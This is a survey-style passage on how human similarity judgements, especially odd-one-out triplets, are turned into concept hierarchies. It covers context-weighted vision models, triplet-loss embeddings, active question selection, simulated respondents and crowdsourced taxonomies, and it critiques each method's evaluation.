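The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more basic objection in "Seven strictures on similarity" (1972). He argued that calling two things similar means very little unless one specifies in what respect, and any two things are similar in some respect.

There are 16 ways to pick out some, all or none of a spaniel, a beagle, an owl and a truck. If each way counts as a property, the spaniel and the beagle share exactly four properties, and so do the spaniel and the truck. If every property counted equally, any two things would be as similar as any other two. The ordering a person gives when asked "which is the odd one out?" must therefore come from giving some properties more weight than others, and the question doesn't specify the weights.

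People probably give some properties more weight than others, partly because of how properties occur together in the world. Rosch and colleagues argue that the attributes people can perceive come in bundles, since creatures with feathers usually have wings and creatures with fur usually don't, and that these bundles create natural boundaries between categories. This explanation works well for dogs and chairs, whose shape, use and parts all suggest the same category. It works less well for furniture, whose members share few attributes, and least well for a bagel, which belongs to two bundles. The dispute has continued since, and Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, notes that several theorists doubt whether similarity is defined clearly enough to explain categories.

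Amos Tversky's "Features of similarity" (1977) gave evidence against treating similarity as a distance. People preferred to say that North Korea is like China rather than that China is like North Korea. The distance between two things is the same in both directions, and so is the height of the fork where their branches meet in a tree. Odd-one-out questions can't reveal this asymmetry because none of the three images serves as the reference.

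Tversky's evidence that context changes similarity judgements is a bigger problem for elicitation. When people chose the country most like Austria, they tended to prefer Sweden to Hungary if the third option was Poland, but Hungary to Sweden if it was Norway. No fixed set of distances between countries can produce that reversal. Schmidt and colleagues collected judgements of chrome and moonstone that shifted in a similar way.

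Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances in a geometric model can still predict human judgements very well if some dimensions are stretched and others shrunk to suit each context. On this view, a person has a single map that can be stretched differently in each context, and each stretching could yield a different tree.

### The deer, the dog, the canoe and the horse-cart

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to vision models in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. They used ImageNet-HSJ, a set of human similarity judgements that Roads and Love published in 2021. Each participant saw a grid of nine ImageNet photographs and picked the two most similar to the central one. Born and colleagues turned each grid into six triplets, each made of the two chosen photographs and one of the six rejected ones. The central photograph served as the context,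 and the rejected one counted as the odd one out. After they removed triplets with two images of the same class, about 1.26 million remained, and they set aside 125,710 of these for testing.

The model computes the similarity of images i and j in the context c as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A(c) xⱼ, with A(c) = B(c)ᵀ B(c).

Here xᵢ is the network's 768-number vector for image i, after a learned adjustment that is the same in every context, scaled to length one. A(c) is a matrix of weights that depends on the context image. A single layer computes B(c) from that image, and B(c) has only 16 or 32 rows, which limits how many directions the context can emphasise. If A(c) applied no weighting, the formula would be ordinary cosine similarity. As before, the odd one out is the image outside the most similar pair.

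The paper's main example is a triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model groups the cart with the canoe, since both are vehicles. With a deer as context, it groups the cart with the dog, which matches the human choice.

A version with two made-up dimensions, "animal" and "vehicle", shows how this can happen. The dog is at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the horse-cart at (0.6, 0.8). Unweighted, the cart scores 0.8 with the canoe and 0.6 with the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer changes the weights to 1.5 for "animal" and 0.5 for "vehicle", the cart scores 0.4 with the canoe and 0.9 with the dog, so the canoe becomes the odd one out.

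Born and colleagues tested three networks, each both in its original form and after Muttenthaler and colleagues had fine-tuned it on human-like judgements. The table gives the percentage of test triplets on which each version matched the human choice. Guessing would give 33%.

| Network | As supplied | Refitted, no context | Refitted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
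| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT, original | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 15%, measured relative to the refitted model without context. For the human-aligned SigLIP, this is a rise from 59.5% to 68.5%, or nine percentage points. Across all six networks, the relative gain ranges from 11.2% to 17.4%. For the human-aligned networks, refitting without context adds at most 2.4 points, while context adds about nine, so a better fixed map would not have improved them much.

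These data don't show that people lack a fixed hierarchy, because nobody answered the triplets directly. Participants chose the two photographs most like the deer, and a person with a fixed sense of similarity would also choose the dog and the cart if both seemed more like the deer than the canoe did. The models without context never receive the deer, so they lack the image on which participants based their choices. A fairer comparison would use a model with a fixed map that receives the deer and rejects whichever image is farthest from it. Born and colleagues don't report that comparison.

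Their formula could learn that rule. If B(c) had a single row, equal to the deer's list of numbers, the similarity of two images would be the product of their separate similarities to the deer. As long as those similarities are positive, the two images most like the deer would have the highest product. Some unknown part of the nine points may therefore come from comparing each image with the deer, without any change in how the other three relate to each other.

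The example is a bigger problem for a strict tree than for a fixed map. A tree that groups the horse-cart with the canoe under vehicles puts both at the same distance from the deer, so a consistent preference for the cart would contradict it. But only one participant saw each grid, so the data don't show whether any such preference is consistent. Born and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen photographs are more like each other than like the rejected one, a comparison that wasn't part of the original task.

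### Fix the context, draw several trees, or let groups overlap

The simplest response to these problems is to state the context in the question. A researcher who asks "which of these differs most in what it is used for?" has specified the respect in which the images are compared, which answers Goodman's objection, and needs a tree only for that purpose. Someone building a classifier usually has a purpose in mind. But the third image can still shift the judgement, as Poland and Norway did, and instructions may have less effect than hoped. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh found limits on how far a stated context changes the way people categorise, and a technical context made people's judgements no more clear-cut than a practical one.

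Drawing several trees suits foods and animals better, since people seem to have more than one system of categories for them, but it is hard to know which system a given answer came from. Shafto and colleagues address a related problem with a model called CrossCat, which takes a table of objects and features and works out together how many systems of categories there are and which features each explains. Given animals, it assigns "lays eggs" to a system of mammals, birds and so on, and "is dangerous" to a system based on habitat. They tested it against people who sorted drawings of imaginary bugs in as many ways as they could, and it fitted the sorting better than models that settle the features first or the categories first. But its systems are flat groups rather than trees, and it needs a list of features, which triplet answers don't provide. An elicitation study would do better to collect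 the trees separately, with a different instruction for each, even though this takes more questions.

Overlapping groups are the most faithful option for the bagel, which can belong to both grain and breakfast, but they don't help with the car seat. As long as everything in "chair" is also in "furniture", a car seat remains furniture however many other groups it joins. Hampton considered giving each link a strength, so that an item connected to a category by two weak links in a row might not count as a member, but saw problems with this too. It implies that items always become less typical as the category gets broader, and there was no evidence for that. Overlap also makes a classifier's errors harder to grade. Bertinetto and colleagues graded them by the lowest category that contains both the right answer and the wrong one, but when groups overlap there may be several such categories, with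 no rule for choosing among them.

The safest course for a researcher who needs one tree is to fix its purpose, trust the groups around the basic level most, and treat the broad branches as provisional until the same people produce them again when asked with different third images.

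## How a hierarchy is built from answers, and tests with simulated respondents

After deciding what a tree is for, a researcher still has to turn a few thousand answers into a hierarchy that covers a whole image collection. One method comes from Eindhoven University of Technology. Hellinga and Menkovski published the first version in 2019, using anchored questions, and Yin and colleagues published a version with odd-one-out questions in 2020.

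The researcher first asks the respondent a batch of random questions and trains a neural network on the answers to position images near each other if the person finds them similar. Clustering these positions produces a tree. The researcher can also use the positions to predict answers, and choose questions for the next batch whose answers are still uncertain. The network is then retrained on all the answers so far, and the cycle repeats until further questions stop being useful.

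### Training an embedding on the answers

The network takes a picture and returns its position, and training uses no class names. Each anchored answer supplies an anchor x, the image x⁺ that the person found more like it, and the image x⁻ that the person found less like it. The network computes positions for all three, and training adjusts it to reduce the triplet loss, a measure familiar from face recognition:

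loss = max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α)

Here d is the squared distance between two positions, and α is the margin, which Hellinga and Menkovski set at 0.2. The loss is zero once the rejected image is farther from the anchor than the chosen image by at least the margin. Until then, each adjustment moves the chosen image towards the anchor and the rejected one away from it. The margin stops the network from bringing the loss to zero by putting every image in the same place, since all the distances would then be equal and the loss would be 0.2 on every question.

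An odd-one-out answer has no anchor. It gives a pair, p₁ and p₂, and an odd image n. Yin and colleagues handle this with a dual-triplet loss, which applies the same idea twice and lets each of the paired images serve once as the anchor:

loss = max(0, d(p₁, p₂) − d(p₁, n) + m) + max(0, d(p₁, p₂) − d(p₂, n) + m)

Here d is the ordinary distance and m is the margin. Suppose the network puts the spaniel and the beagle 0.5 apart, with the truck 0.7 from the spaniel and 1.2 from the beagle, and the margin is 0.4. The first term is 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.2. The second is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.4 = −0.3, which counts as 0. The network's distances already match the person's choice of the truck as the odd one out, but the truck is still too close to the spaniel. Training therefore moves the truck and the spaniel apart and brings the dogs together, but does not act on the distance between the truck and the beagle.

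A constant margin requires the same gap for every answer, which is crude for a deep tree, where a truck should end up far from two dogs but a beagle only a little way from two spaniels. Yin and colleagues instead used an adaptive margin, which can differ from question to question. The loss depends heavily on the size of the margin. With the distances above, a margin of 0.1 would give no loss, and a margin of 0.8 would give losses of 0.6 and 0.1.

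The Eindhoven researchers later dropped this refinement when they worked on a simpler task. Yin, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Semantic Segmentation using Psychometric Learning*, compared constant and adaptive margins on a medical image. The two did about equally well with a margin of 0.2, but with a margin of 0.8 the constant version's final tree scored 97 out of 100 and the adaptive version's scored 91. They suggest that the extra variables make training unstable, and that the trees in their images were too shallow to need them.

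### Turning positions into a tree

Hellinga and Menkovski cluster once, after the last round. They measure the distance between two groups by their farthest-apart members and merge two groups at a time, so every fork in the hierarchy has two branches.

Yin and colleagues build the tree from the top down, using K-means to divide the images into K groups, each clustered around its own centre, and then to divide each group again. K can be three or more, so a group can split into more than two branches. They use the silhouette score to choose K and to decide when to stop. For each image, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The image's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A score near 1 means that the image is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a score near 0 means that it is about equally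 close to its own group and the nearest other one.

The silhouette score helps prevent splitting a compact clump, but it detects scales poorly. Splitting the four grey patches from earlier (brightness 0, 10, 21 and 33) into a dark pair and a light pair gives an average silhouette of 0.47, which looks like fairly good evidence for two clusters.

### Choosing the next questions

A question is worth asking if the researcher can't already guess the answer. Both versions of the method estimate how predictable an answer is from the respondent's answers to similar questions, meaning those whose images lie close together in the current embedding. If a person has picked a truck as the odd one out beside two dogs, the network will probably learn little from the same question with a different truck and two other dogs.

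Hellinga and Menkovski draw candidate questions from pools of close neighbours, each gathered around a randomly chosen image. This supplies the close comparisons that the fine branches need. They then score each candidate with a Bayes factor, a number that compares how well two explanations account for the same data. Suppose the respondent has answered n similar questions and chose the first option k times. If the respondent has no preference and is in effect tossing a coin, the probability of that result is C(n, k) × 0.5ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. If the respondent has some preference of unknown strength, and every strength is equally likely beforehand, then every value of k from 0 to n is equally likely and the probability is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives

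BF = C(n, k) × 0.5ⁿ × (n + 1).

A high score means that the answers look like coin tosses, so the researcher asks the question. The algorithm requires a score above 0.75. After four similar answers, a 2–2 split scores 6 × 0.0625 × 5 = 1.875, so the researcher asks the question. A 4–0 split scores 0.31, so the researcher skips it. The written explanation sets the threshold at 1, which matters only in a few cases. For example, a 4–1 split scores 0.94, which is high enough to ask the question under the algorithm's threshold but not under the explanation's.

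The rule drops some questions very early. Two similar answers that agree score exactly 0.75, which isn't above the threshold, even though a respondent tossing a coin would agree with themselves half the time. As a partial safeguard, one fifth of the questions in each new batch are random, and the rest come from the top of the ranking.

A more awkward problem is that the score doesn't distinguish between questions the network hasn't learned and questions the person has no settled view on. An even split scores 1.875 after four answers and 3.7 after twenty. So if someone doesn't care whether a bagel goes with pasta or with eggs, the rule ranks questions about it higher the more often the person has answered them.

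In their 2021 study, Yin and colleagues try to deal with this using a rule that tracks three options instead of two. The rule uses a Dirichlet distribution, the usual way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. Each option starts with a count of 1, and each similar answer adds 1 to the option that the person chose. The expected probability of an option is its count divided by the total. After six similar answers for the same option, the counts are 7, 1 and 1, so that option has an expected probability of 78%. If that is above a chosen threshold, the researcher drops the question as predictable.

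A second test is supposed to remove questions that remain ambiguous however often the person answers similar ones. It uses the variance of the probabilities, and here the 2020 paper is inconsistent: it tells the reader to select questions with high variance and then to reject questions whose variance is too high. The 2021 study keeps only the instruction to reject, which fits the stated aim but doesn't quite work as written. Under the standard formula, the variance for an option with expected probability p after n similar answers is

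p(1 − p) / (n + 4).

The variance is 0.056 with no answers, 0.022 after six answers that split evenly, and 0.017 after six that agree. For any fixed number of answers, ambiguous questions have higher variance, as the researchers want. But questions about which nothing is known have the highest variance, so a rule that rejects high variance would reject them first. The test makes sense only once the person has answered a reasonable number of similar questions. Anyone reproducing the method has to settle this detail themselves.

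### Correcting a tree instead of answering questions

An older approach has the person correct the tree as it is being built. Vikram and Dasgupta (2016), in *Interactive Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering*, start with a tree built from the data alone. The program shows the user the part of the tree that covers about ten items. The user either accepts it or corrects one mistake with a triplet, for instance that the elephant and the tiger belong in a group without the snake. The program changes the tree to fit the correction and shows another part.

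The approach is Bayesian because the program considers a range of plausible trees. It starts from the Dirichlet diffusion tree, a probability model of how branching data arise, which gives high probability to trees that keep similar items together. The program then repeatedly cuts off a random branch and reattaches it elsewhere, spending more time on more probable trees. Each correction from the user rules out some of the places where a branch can go. Vikram and Dasgupta prove that, even with these restrictions, the search can still reach every tree that fits the corrections.

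The many plausible trees also help choose which items to show the user. If the distance between two items is small in some sampled trees and large in others, their placement is uncertain. Vikram and Dasgupta draw 20 random sets of ten items and show the user the set in which these distances vary most. They alternate these sets with random ones, because otherwise the program would never ask about a mistake that all the trees share. Hellinga and Menkovski choose one fifth of their questions at random, which serves the same purpose.

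They tested the idea with simulated users on four small collections: 150 handwritten digits, 150 iris flowers, 93 animals and 150 newsgroup articles. The score was the share of the target tree's triplets that the program's tree got wrong. Apart from an unrealistic version in which the user inspects the entire tree, the alternating displays needed the fewest queries. Simple odd-one-out questions about three random items did worst. However, this comparison ignores the effort each query takes. A person would have to study a tree of ten items to find an error that a simulated user finds instantly. The score also ignores extra distinctions in the program's tree, so a tree with invented subdivisions can still get a perfect score.

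The two approaches differ most in how they handle contradictions. Vikram and Dasgupta treat every correction as binding and assume that some tree satisfies them all, leaving the case where none does to future work. If a user's corrections contradict each other, no such tree exists, and the procedure that incorporates the new correction reports an error. In the Eindhoven method, the triplet loss adjusts positions in an embedding to fit each answer, so contradictory answers lead to a compromise. This makes the method usable with real people, but it hides their contradictions from the researcher.

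### Simulated respondents on CIFAR-10

No one can directly observe a person's concept hierarchy to check whether an elicited tree is right. The Eindhoven researchers therefore also tested their method on simulated respondents, which are programs that answer from a tree fixed in advance. These programs answer consistently, so any difference between the original tree and the recovered one comes from the method.

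The tests use dendrogram purity to compare the two trees. Each pair of images from the same group in the original tree gets a score, based on the smallest group in the recovered tree that contains both. The score is the share of that smallest group that belongs to the original group, and the purity is the average score over all such pairs. For example, if the original group is three dogs, the recovered tree might join two of them, then add a truck, then the third dog. The first pair of dogs scores 1. For the other two pairs, the smallest group containing both dogs has all four images, three of them dogs, so each pair scores 0.75. The average is 0.83.

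Yin and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. With their first simulated respondent, the full method reached a purity of 90.93 out of 100, compared with 77.84 when the questions were random and 75.5 for a tree from a network trained on the ordinary labels. On these figures, replacing labels with random comparisons adds only about 2.3 points, and most of the improvement comes from choosing the questions well.

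The paper gives the number of questions as 3,400 in one place and 4,000 in another. The schedule was 1,000 questions in the first round and 600 in each of five more, for a total of 4,000. The 3,400 figure is probably a mistake, since it would be the total with only four further rounds.

Four thousand questions is a lot for a tree of ten classes. If the researcher already has the labels, arranging the classes takes at most 21 well-chosen questions, provided the answers contain no errors. Most of the 4,000 answers go into teaching the network to recognise the classes, which is easier to do with labels. The comparison with a label-trained network therefore makes the method look somewhat better than it should. A fairer comparison would give that network the labels and the answers to a couple of dozen questions about how the classes relate. The method is more attractive for a collection that has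 no list of classes, or whose list is too coarse.

Yin and colleagues also pooled the answers of three simulated respondents and built one tree from all of them. Pooling is harmless as long as the trees agree, since each respondent just adds more answers. If they disagree, the pooled answers may fit no tree even though each respondent is perfectly consistent. Take four images and three respondents:

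- The first pairs A with B and C with D.
- The second pairs A with B, then adds C, then D.
- The third pairs B with C, then adds D, then A.

Two of the three put A and B together against C, and two put A and B together against D. Two put C and D together against A, and two put B and C together against D. These majority answers are the same as those of the person who sorted the grey patches by brightness, and no tree fits them. A pooled tree can thus misrepresent the majority on some questions even when no respondent's answers are noisy, and the network that builds the tree produces no warning.

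### Patches of a single image

The 2021 study of segmentation, which means dividing an image into meaningful regions, gives the clearest evidence that the answers contain information the labels lack. Yin and colleagues cut an image into small patches of adjoining, similar pixels and asked which of three patches was least like the others.

The first test image was artificial, with nine kinds of region that combined three shades of green with three textures (lines, dots and triangles). One simulated respondent grouped the regions by shade first, then by texture within each shade. The other grouped them by texture first, then by shade. Both respondents' labels are identical, so a network trained on labels gets no information about which tree it should produce.

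The second image was a slide of breast tissue with regions of normal tissue, benign tissue, in situ cancer and invasive cancer. One simulated expert first separated normal tissue from everything else, while the other first separated cancer from non-cancer, which put benign tissue in the same group as normal tissue. The table gives the dendrogram purity for the full method and two other methods. One clusters the internal representation of a network trained on labels, and the other divides the image by its visible contours, without human input.

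| Image | Respondent's first split | Contours only | Label-trained | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Shade | 48.86 | 71.16 | 99.83 |
| Artificial | Texture | 44.71 | 73.19 | 93.47 |
| Tissue | Healthy or not | 47.70 | 89.14 | 94.26 |
| Tissue | Cancer or not | 48.63 | 88.81 | 97.97 |

On the artificial image, the method recovered two different trees from the same pixels when only the respondents' answers differed. A network trained on labels can't do this, and it scores in the low seventies against both respondents, because it can distinguish the nine kinds of region but has no information about which grouping comes first.

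Answers have less of an advantage over labels on the tissue image, because there are only four classes and labels alone already come close. The study's comparison of margins used the same image and measured purity after each round, starting with 1,000 answers and adding 1,500 each time. With a constant margin of 0.2, purity was 62.9 after the first round, 87.2 after 4,000 answers and 91.7 after 5,500. The label-trained network reached about 89 with one label for each of the 2,574 patches, so the answers gave higher purity only when there were roughly twice as many of them as labels. Once the patches have labels, a pathologist could supply the rest of the tree by answering four questions, one for each possible triplet of classes.

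Yin and colleagues reduce the burden on people by generating extra answers from the ones they give. If a person picks patch c as the odd one out from a, b and c, the program finds each patch's nearest neighbour in the embedding and records the same answer for those three neighbours. This doubled the training data for the tissue image. Copying answers helped only slightly on the artificial image, where choosing questions well made a noticeable difference. Copied answers can add little when the network already places the patches and their neighbours almost together, and they reinforce the network's mistake if it has placed two different kinds of patch close together.

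### Matching images at a higher level

The method can also help a classifier with things it has never seen. In few-shot learning, a model gets one or a few labelled examples of each new class and has to match further images to them. Normally each of those images belongs to the same class as one of the examples, but Yin, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Semantic-Based Few-Shot Learning by Interactive Psychometric Testing*. If the examples are a lion, a bike and an apple, and the new image is a tiger, the model should choose the lion, because both are large carnivores.

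To measure the distance between two classes, they take the height of the lowest group containing both, much as Bertinetto and colleagues did to grade errors, but divide it by the height of the whole tree. In their three-layer tree, the lowest group containing both the wolf and the lion is the carnivores, one step up, so their distance is 1/3. The right answer for a new image is the example with the smallest distance from it.

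The tree combined CIFAR-100's fine and coarse labels with an added top layer that separates living from non-living things. The paper counts ten groups in the middle layer, although CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses. Sixty classes were used for training and the other 40 for testing. The network first learned general visual features from the unlabelled training images by matching two altered versions of the same picture. The researchers then froze that network and trained a small second network on top of it, using the dual-triplet loss and 1,000 answers from a simulated respondent. They compared this method with a prototypical network, a standard few-shot method, trained on all 36,000 labels.

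| Test | Labels: 36,000 | Answers: 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 examples, exact class present | 57.52% | 52.57% |
| 5 examples, closest in the tree | 42.37% | 52.35% |
| 20 examples, exact class present | 31.18% | 28.75% |
| 20 examples, closest in the tree | 19.81% | 27.16% |

With five examples, the answers improved higher-level matching by ten percentage points but lowered ordinary accuracy by five. The tree transferred to 40 classes that the respondent never answered questions about, which is more useful than recovering a tree over familiar classes. These networks are small by current standards, and their accuracies are informative only in comparison with each other.

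In this comparison, however, the respondent answered from the same tree that the researchers used for grading, while the label-trained network never had access to it. Giving it access would only have required someone to place 60 classes in the tree, which is much less work than answering 1,000 questions. Comparing 1,000 answers with 36,000 labels also ignores that the first network had learned from the training images before any questions were asked, which left much less to learn from the answers. The results start at 500 answers, so they don't show how well that network's features would have done without any. Accuracy at higher-level matching rose between 500 and 1,000 answers and then leveled off. Yin and colleagues attribute the plateau to the frozen network, since only the small network on top of it could keep learning.

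A tree like this one doesn't always determine the answer to an odd-one-out question. A trout, a beetle and a rose are all living things from different superclasses, so the tree gives no reason to single out any of them. With 20 superclasses, between a fifth and a quarter of random triplets are tied in this way, depending on whether fruit and vegetables count as living. The paper describes a respondent that always answers precisely, which leaves unclear what it does with these triplets.

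### When the respondent has no tree

The simulated respondents all answer from a tree, and the method can recover that tree, at least when the respondent makes no mistakes. These results aren't evidence that people have such a tree, because clustering produces one from any set of answers.

A respondent judging the artificial image might sometimes go by shade and sometimes by texture, as people do with foods that belong both to a kind and to a meal. Shown dark lines, dark dots and light lines, this person would sometimes pick the light lines as the odd one out and sometimes the dark dots. The triplet loss would pull the dark lines towards both of the others. The clustering step would then have to put either shade or texture at the top of the hierarchy, and chance variation in the answers would probably decide which. The resulting dendrogram would look as tidy as the two that the study recovered.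 Running the method on a simulated respondent like this one would be a good test of whether a researcher could notice that the answers mixed two criteria.

A stricter clustering step could catch some of these cases. Dreveton, Grossglauser and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics*, keep a group only if any two of its members are more similar to each other than either is to anything outside. They build an ordinary binary tree, then delete every group that fails this test. They prove that the farthest-member, nearest-member and average rules all lead to the same tree after this pruning, which removes one arbitrary choice. If the data contain no hierarchy, the result is a star, with every item attached directly to the top.

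Pruning keeps the dark pair of grey patches, because its members are 10 apart and the next patch is 11 away. It removes the light pair, because its members are 12 apart and one of them is only 11 from a dark patch. The pruned tree no longer contradicts any of the person's answers, though it keeps one group that is really just two neighbouring points on a scale. The requirement is also so strict that one badly placed image in a large collection can cause a sensible group to be deleted, so a researcher who gets a star can't be sure that the respondent had no hierarchy. And pruning uses the distances in the embedding, after the network has smoothed over any contradictions in the answers.

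More recent work uses less idealized artificial respondents. The one that Braverman and colleagues analyse makes permanent errors, though its answers are still based on a true tree. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) moves further from the simulations by using a language model to answer triplet questions about pieces of text. It then combines several trees built from the answers. No one has written a tree into the model beforehand, so its answers, like a person's, may or may not fit one. A researcher can check this with the same test on random foursomes.

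## Hierarchies drawn from single annotators and from crowds

Experiments with people are harder to evaluate than simulations because there is no known tree to compare the result with. The studies that collected answers from people range from one person sorting pictures of clothes to more than 12,000 people judging photographs of everyday objects.

### Shapes and clothes

The Eindhoven researchers started with coloured shapes because they could test an expectation from psychology. People who learn a word for a new object tend to extend it to other objects of the same shape, whatever their colour, a tendency known as the shape bias. Hellinga and Menkovski drew 135 objects (nine shapes, each in three thicknesses and five colours) and asked anchored questions about them. After 840 answers, the tree separated circles, triangles and rectangles, and below that, circles from ovals and horizontal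 rectangles from squares and upright ones. The triangles divided less clearly, perhaps because a stretched triangle, unlike a stretched circle, has no name of its own. None of these splits was based on colour or thickness.

In 2020, Yin and colleagues asked one participant 1,800 odd-one-out questions about a similar set. The resulting tree had four layers and divided the images first by kind of shape, then by the direction in which the shape was stretched, then by thickness. Most groups were completely pure. A few images were in the wrong group, which Yin and colleagues attributed to mistaken answers.

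The method can handle a real person's mistakes, but this was an easy test, because someone who decides early on to judge by shape and sticks to it behaves much like a simulated respondent. The shape bias is also a finding about word learning, so it is only a rough guide to how a person should judge similarity.

Clothes are more interesting because nobody knew in advance how the tree should look. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, such as pullover, coat, sneaker and sandal. Hellinga and Menkovski collected 1,700 answers about which item looked more like the anchor. Their tree separated clothes, bags and shoes, and further down divided the sandals into high-heeled and flat, a distinction the labels lack. Yin and colleagues used 900 of the pictures and 1,800 answers from one participant. Their tree grouped bags and shoes together as accessories, apart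 from clothes. It then divided the tops by sleeve length, so long-sleeved items from several classes ended up in one group.

The groups that the tree adds below the labels make sense, as claimed. Depth alone would not be an achievement, since any dendrogram of 900 images can continue down to single images. It is unclear whether the extra groups came from the person. Heels and sleeves change the outline of an item, and the network that positions the images works from the pictures. It could have placed heeled sandals together because they look alike, even if the person had never compared a heeled sandal with a flat one. Out of 600 random questions about those 900 pictures, fewer than one on average would show three sandals. Both studies chose later questions partly from close neighbours, so there must have been more than that, but neither reports how many.

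### A score that penalises finer groups

Hellinga and Menkovski scored their clothing tree by how well its groups matched the ten labels. They used normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1. In its most common form it is

NMI = 2 × I(C, L) / (H(C) + H(L)).

H(L) is the uncertainty about an image's label, H(C) is the uncertainty about its cluster, and I(C, L) is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The score is 1 if the clusters and labels divide the images identically, and 0 if knowing an image's cluster gives no information about its label. The tree was cut at successive levels and compared with a tree built from raw pixels, without any human answers.

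| Clusters (at most) | Raw pixels | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.392 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.491 |
| 8 | 0.426 | 0.583 |
| 16 | 0.487 | 0.562 |
| 32 | 0.499 | 0.520 |

The human answers help most near the top of the hierarchy, where they train the network to separate bags from shoes. The score peaks at eight clusters, close to the number of labels, and then falls. By 32 clusters, the advantage over raw pixels has shrunk to 0.021.

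The score would fall at the lower branches even if they were perfect. Suppose a tree first recovers ten equal classes exactly, for a score of 1, and then divides each class cleanly into two halves, such as heeled and flat sandals. The clusters still determine every label, but H(C) rises, so the score drops to 0.87. With four clean subgroups per class, it is 0.77. The drop from 0.583 to 0.520 could therefore occur whether the lower branches follow the person's distinctions faithfully or are mostly noise.

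Groups that cut across the labels score even lower. For example, a set might contain equal numbers of shirts and dresses, half of each with long sleeves. If a respondent groups them only by sleeve length, a method that recovers those groups perfectly scores 0. Yin and colleagues avoided this by calculating accuracy only for groups made up of the original classes, which left the sleeve groups without a score. They also point out that dendrogram purity, the measure they used for simulations, needs a tree known in advance.

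Agreement with the labels is still worth reporting for the upper branches, as a check that the network has learned anything, but it doesn't show whether the method has found what it was designed to find.

### Checking a tree without an answer key

The person can still answer more questions, and the most direct check is again how well the tree predicts held-out answers. To test the heel distinction, each of these questions would need to show three sandals, preferably in pictures that the network has not seen in training. Random questions would rarely do so, since only about two in 200 questions about the 900 clothing pictures would show three items of the same class.

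Asking a person the same questions twice shows how accurately a tree could predict their answers. A tree that predicts 73% of the answers is doing very well if the person gives the same answer to a repeated question only 75% of the time, but it is missing much of what it could predict if they do so 95% of the time. Repeating a hundred questions would take a few minutes.

Comparing the tree with a second annotator's answers tests whether it is particular to one person or more widely shared. If the first person's tree predicts the second person's answers about sandals nearly as well as it predicts the first person's own answers, then the heel distinction is probably shared. Neither Eindhoven study reports any of these checks for its human participants, so their clothing trees are best taken as demonstrations that the method can produce a sensible tree from a couple of thousand answers.

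### A distribution over trees

Using more annotators introduces disagreement, which can be handled in several ways. Sun and colleagues keep many possible trees, each with a probability. Their respondents answer true-or-false questions about names, such as "Is it correct to say all apples are fruits?" One concept can be the parent of another, so "fruit" can sit above "apple". N concepts can form (N + 1)^(N − 1) such trees, which is 1,296 for five concepts and about 2.4 billion for ten.

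No computer can usefully list that many, so the method stores one weight for each possible link from a parent to a child. The probability of a tree T is

P(T) = (product of the weights of the links in T) / Z,

where Z is the same product summed over all possible trees. A theorem about graphs makes Z easy to compute without listing them. After each answer, trees that agree with it gain probability and the others lose some, by an amount that depends on how reliable the answer seems. The program then looks for a question that would reduce its uncertainty substantially whichever way people answered.

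Sun and colleagues asked online workers whether one concept is a type of another, such as whether an orange is a type of fruit, because the answer doesn't depend on which other concepts are in the list. They avoided asking about direct parents because whether "orange" belongs directly under "fruit" depends on whether the list also contains "citrus fruit", and a worker can't be expected to know the whole list. On a set of 33 labels, they compared the results with WordNet by measuring the chance that a true link gets a higher probability than a false one. This reached 0.97 after 6,000 votes, while an earlier crowdsourcing system, DELUGE, reached 0.82 after 49,500. The comparison again treats a ready-made tree as the truth.

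The results for body parts, kitchen products and food, which had no answer key, are more revealing because they show uncertainty that a single tree would hide. Eight workers answered each question. The most probable food tree puts the tomato under fruit, but there is a substantial probability that it belongs under vegetables. Among body parts, it was uncertain whether the ear belongs to the head or the face, and whether the wrist belongs to the arm or the hand.

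One of the mistakes resembles Hampton's car seat example, except that the relation is "part of" instead of "kind of". The tree attached the thumb and the ring finger directly to the upper body. Only one worker in eight agreed that a ring finger is part of an arm, so the program could not place the ring finger anywhere below "arm". Yet most people would presumably accept that a finger is part of a hand and that a hand is part of an arm.

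The probabilities also need careful reading, because the formula assumes that there is one true tree and treats disagreement as error. Suppose five workers out of eight say that tomatoes are fruits, and the only alternative is vegetables. If the program takes the minority's share as the error rate, the odds are five to three, or 63% for fruit. The figure would be the same whether all eight people were unsure or five botanists disagreed with three cooks. If further groups of eight split the same way, the probability would rise to 74% after the second group and above 99% after the tenth, even though the crowd would be as divided as before.

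The model also treats each link almost independently. A botanist calls tomatoes and cucumbers fruits, while a cook calls them vegetables. If the model gives each a 60% probability of being a fruit, it gives a combined 48% probability to trees that put one under fruit and the other under vegetables, although neither the botanist nor the cook would separate them.

### A million comparisons from thirty thousand screens

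Asking people about names can't reveal distinctions that have no name, such as which dishes taste alike. For *Learning Concept Embeddings with Combined Human-Machine Expertise*, Wilber, Kwak and colleagues (2015) collected 958,400 comparisons of the taste of 10,000 dishes photographed for a recipe website. Taste is a good test of what people add beyond appearance, because foods such as guacamole and wasabi look alike but taste different.

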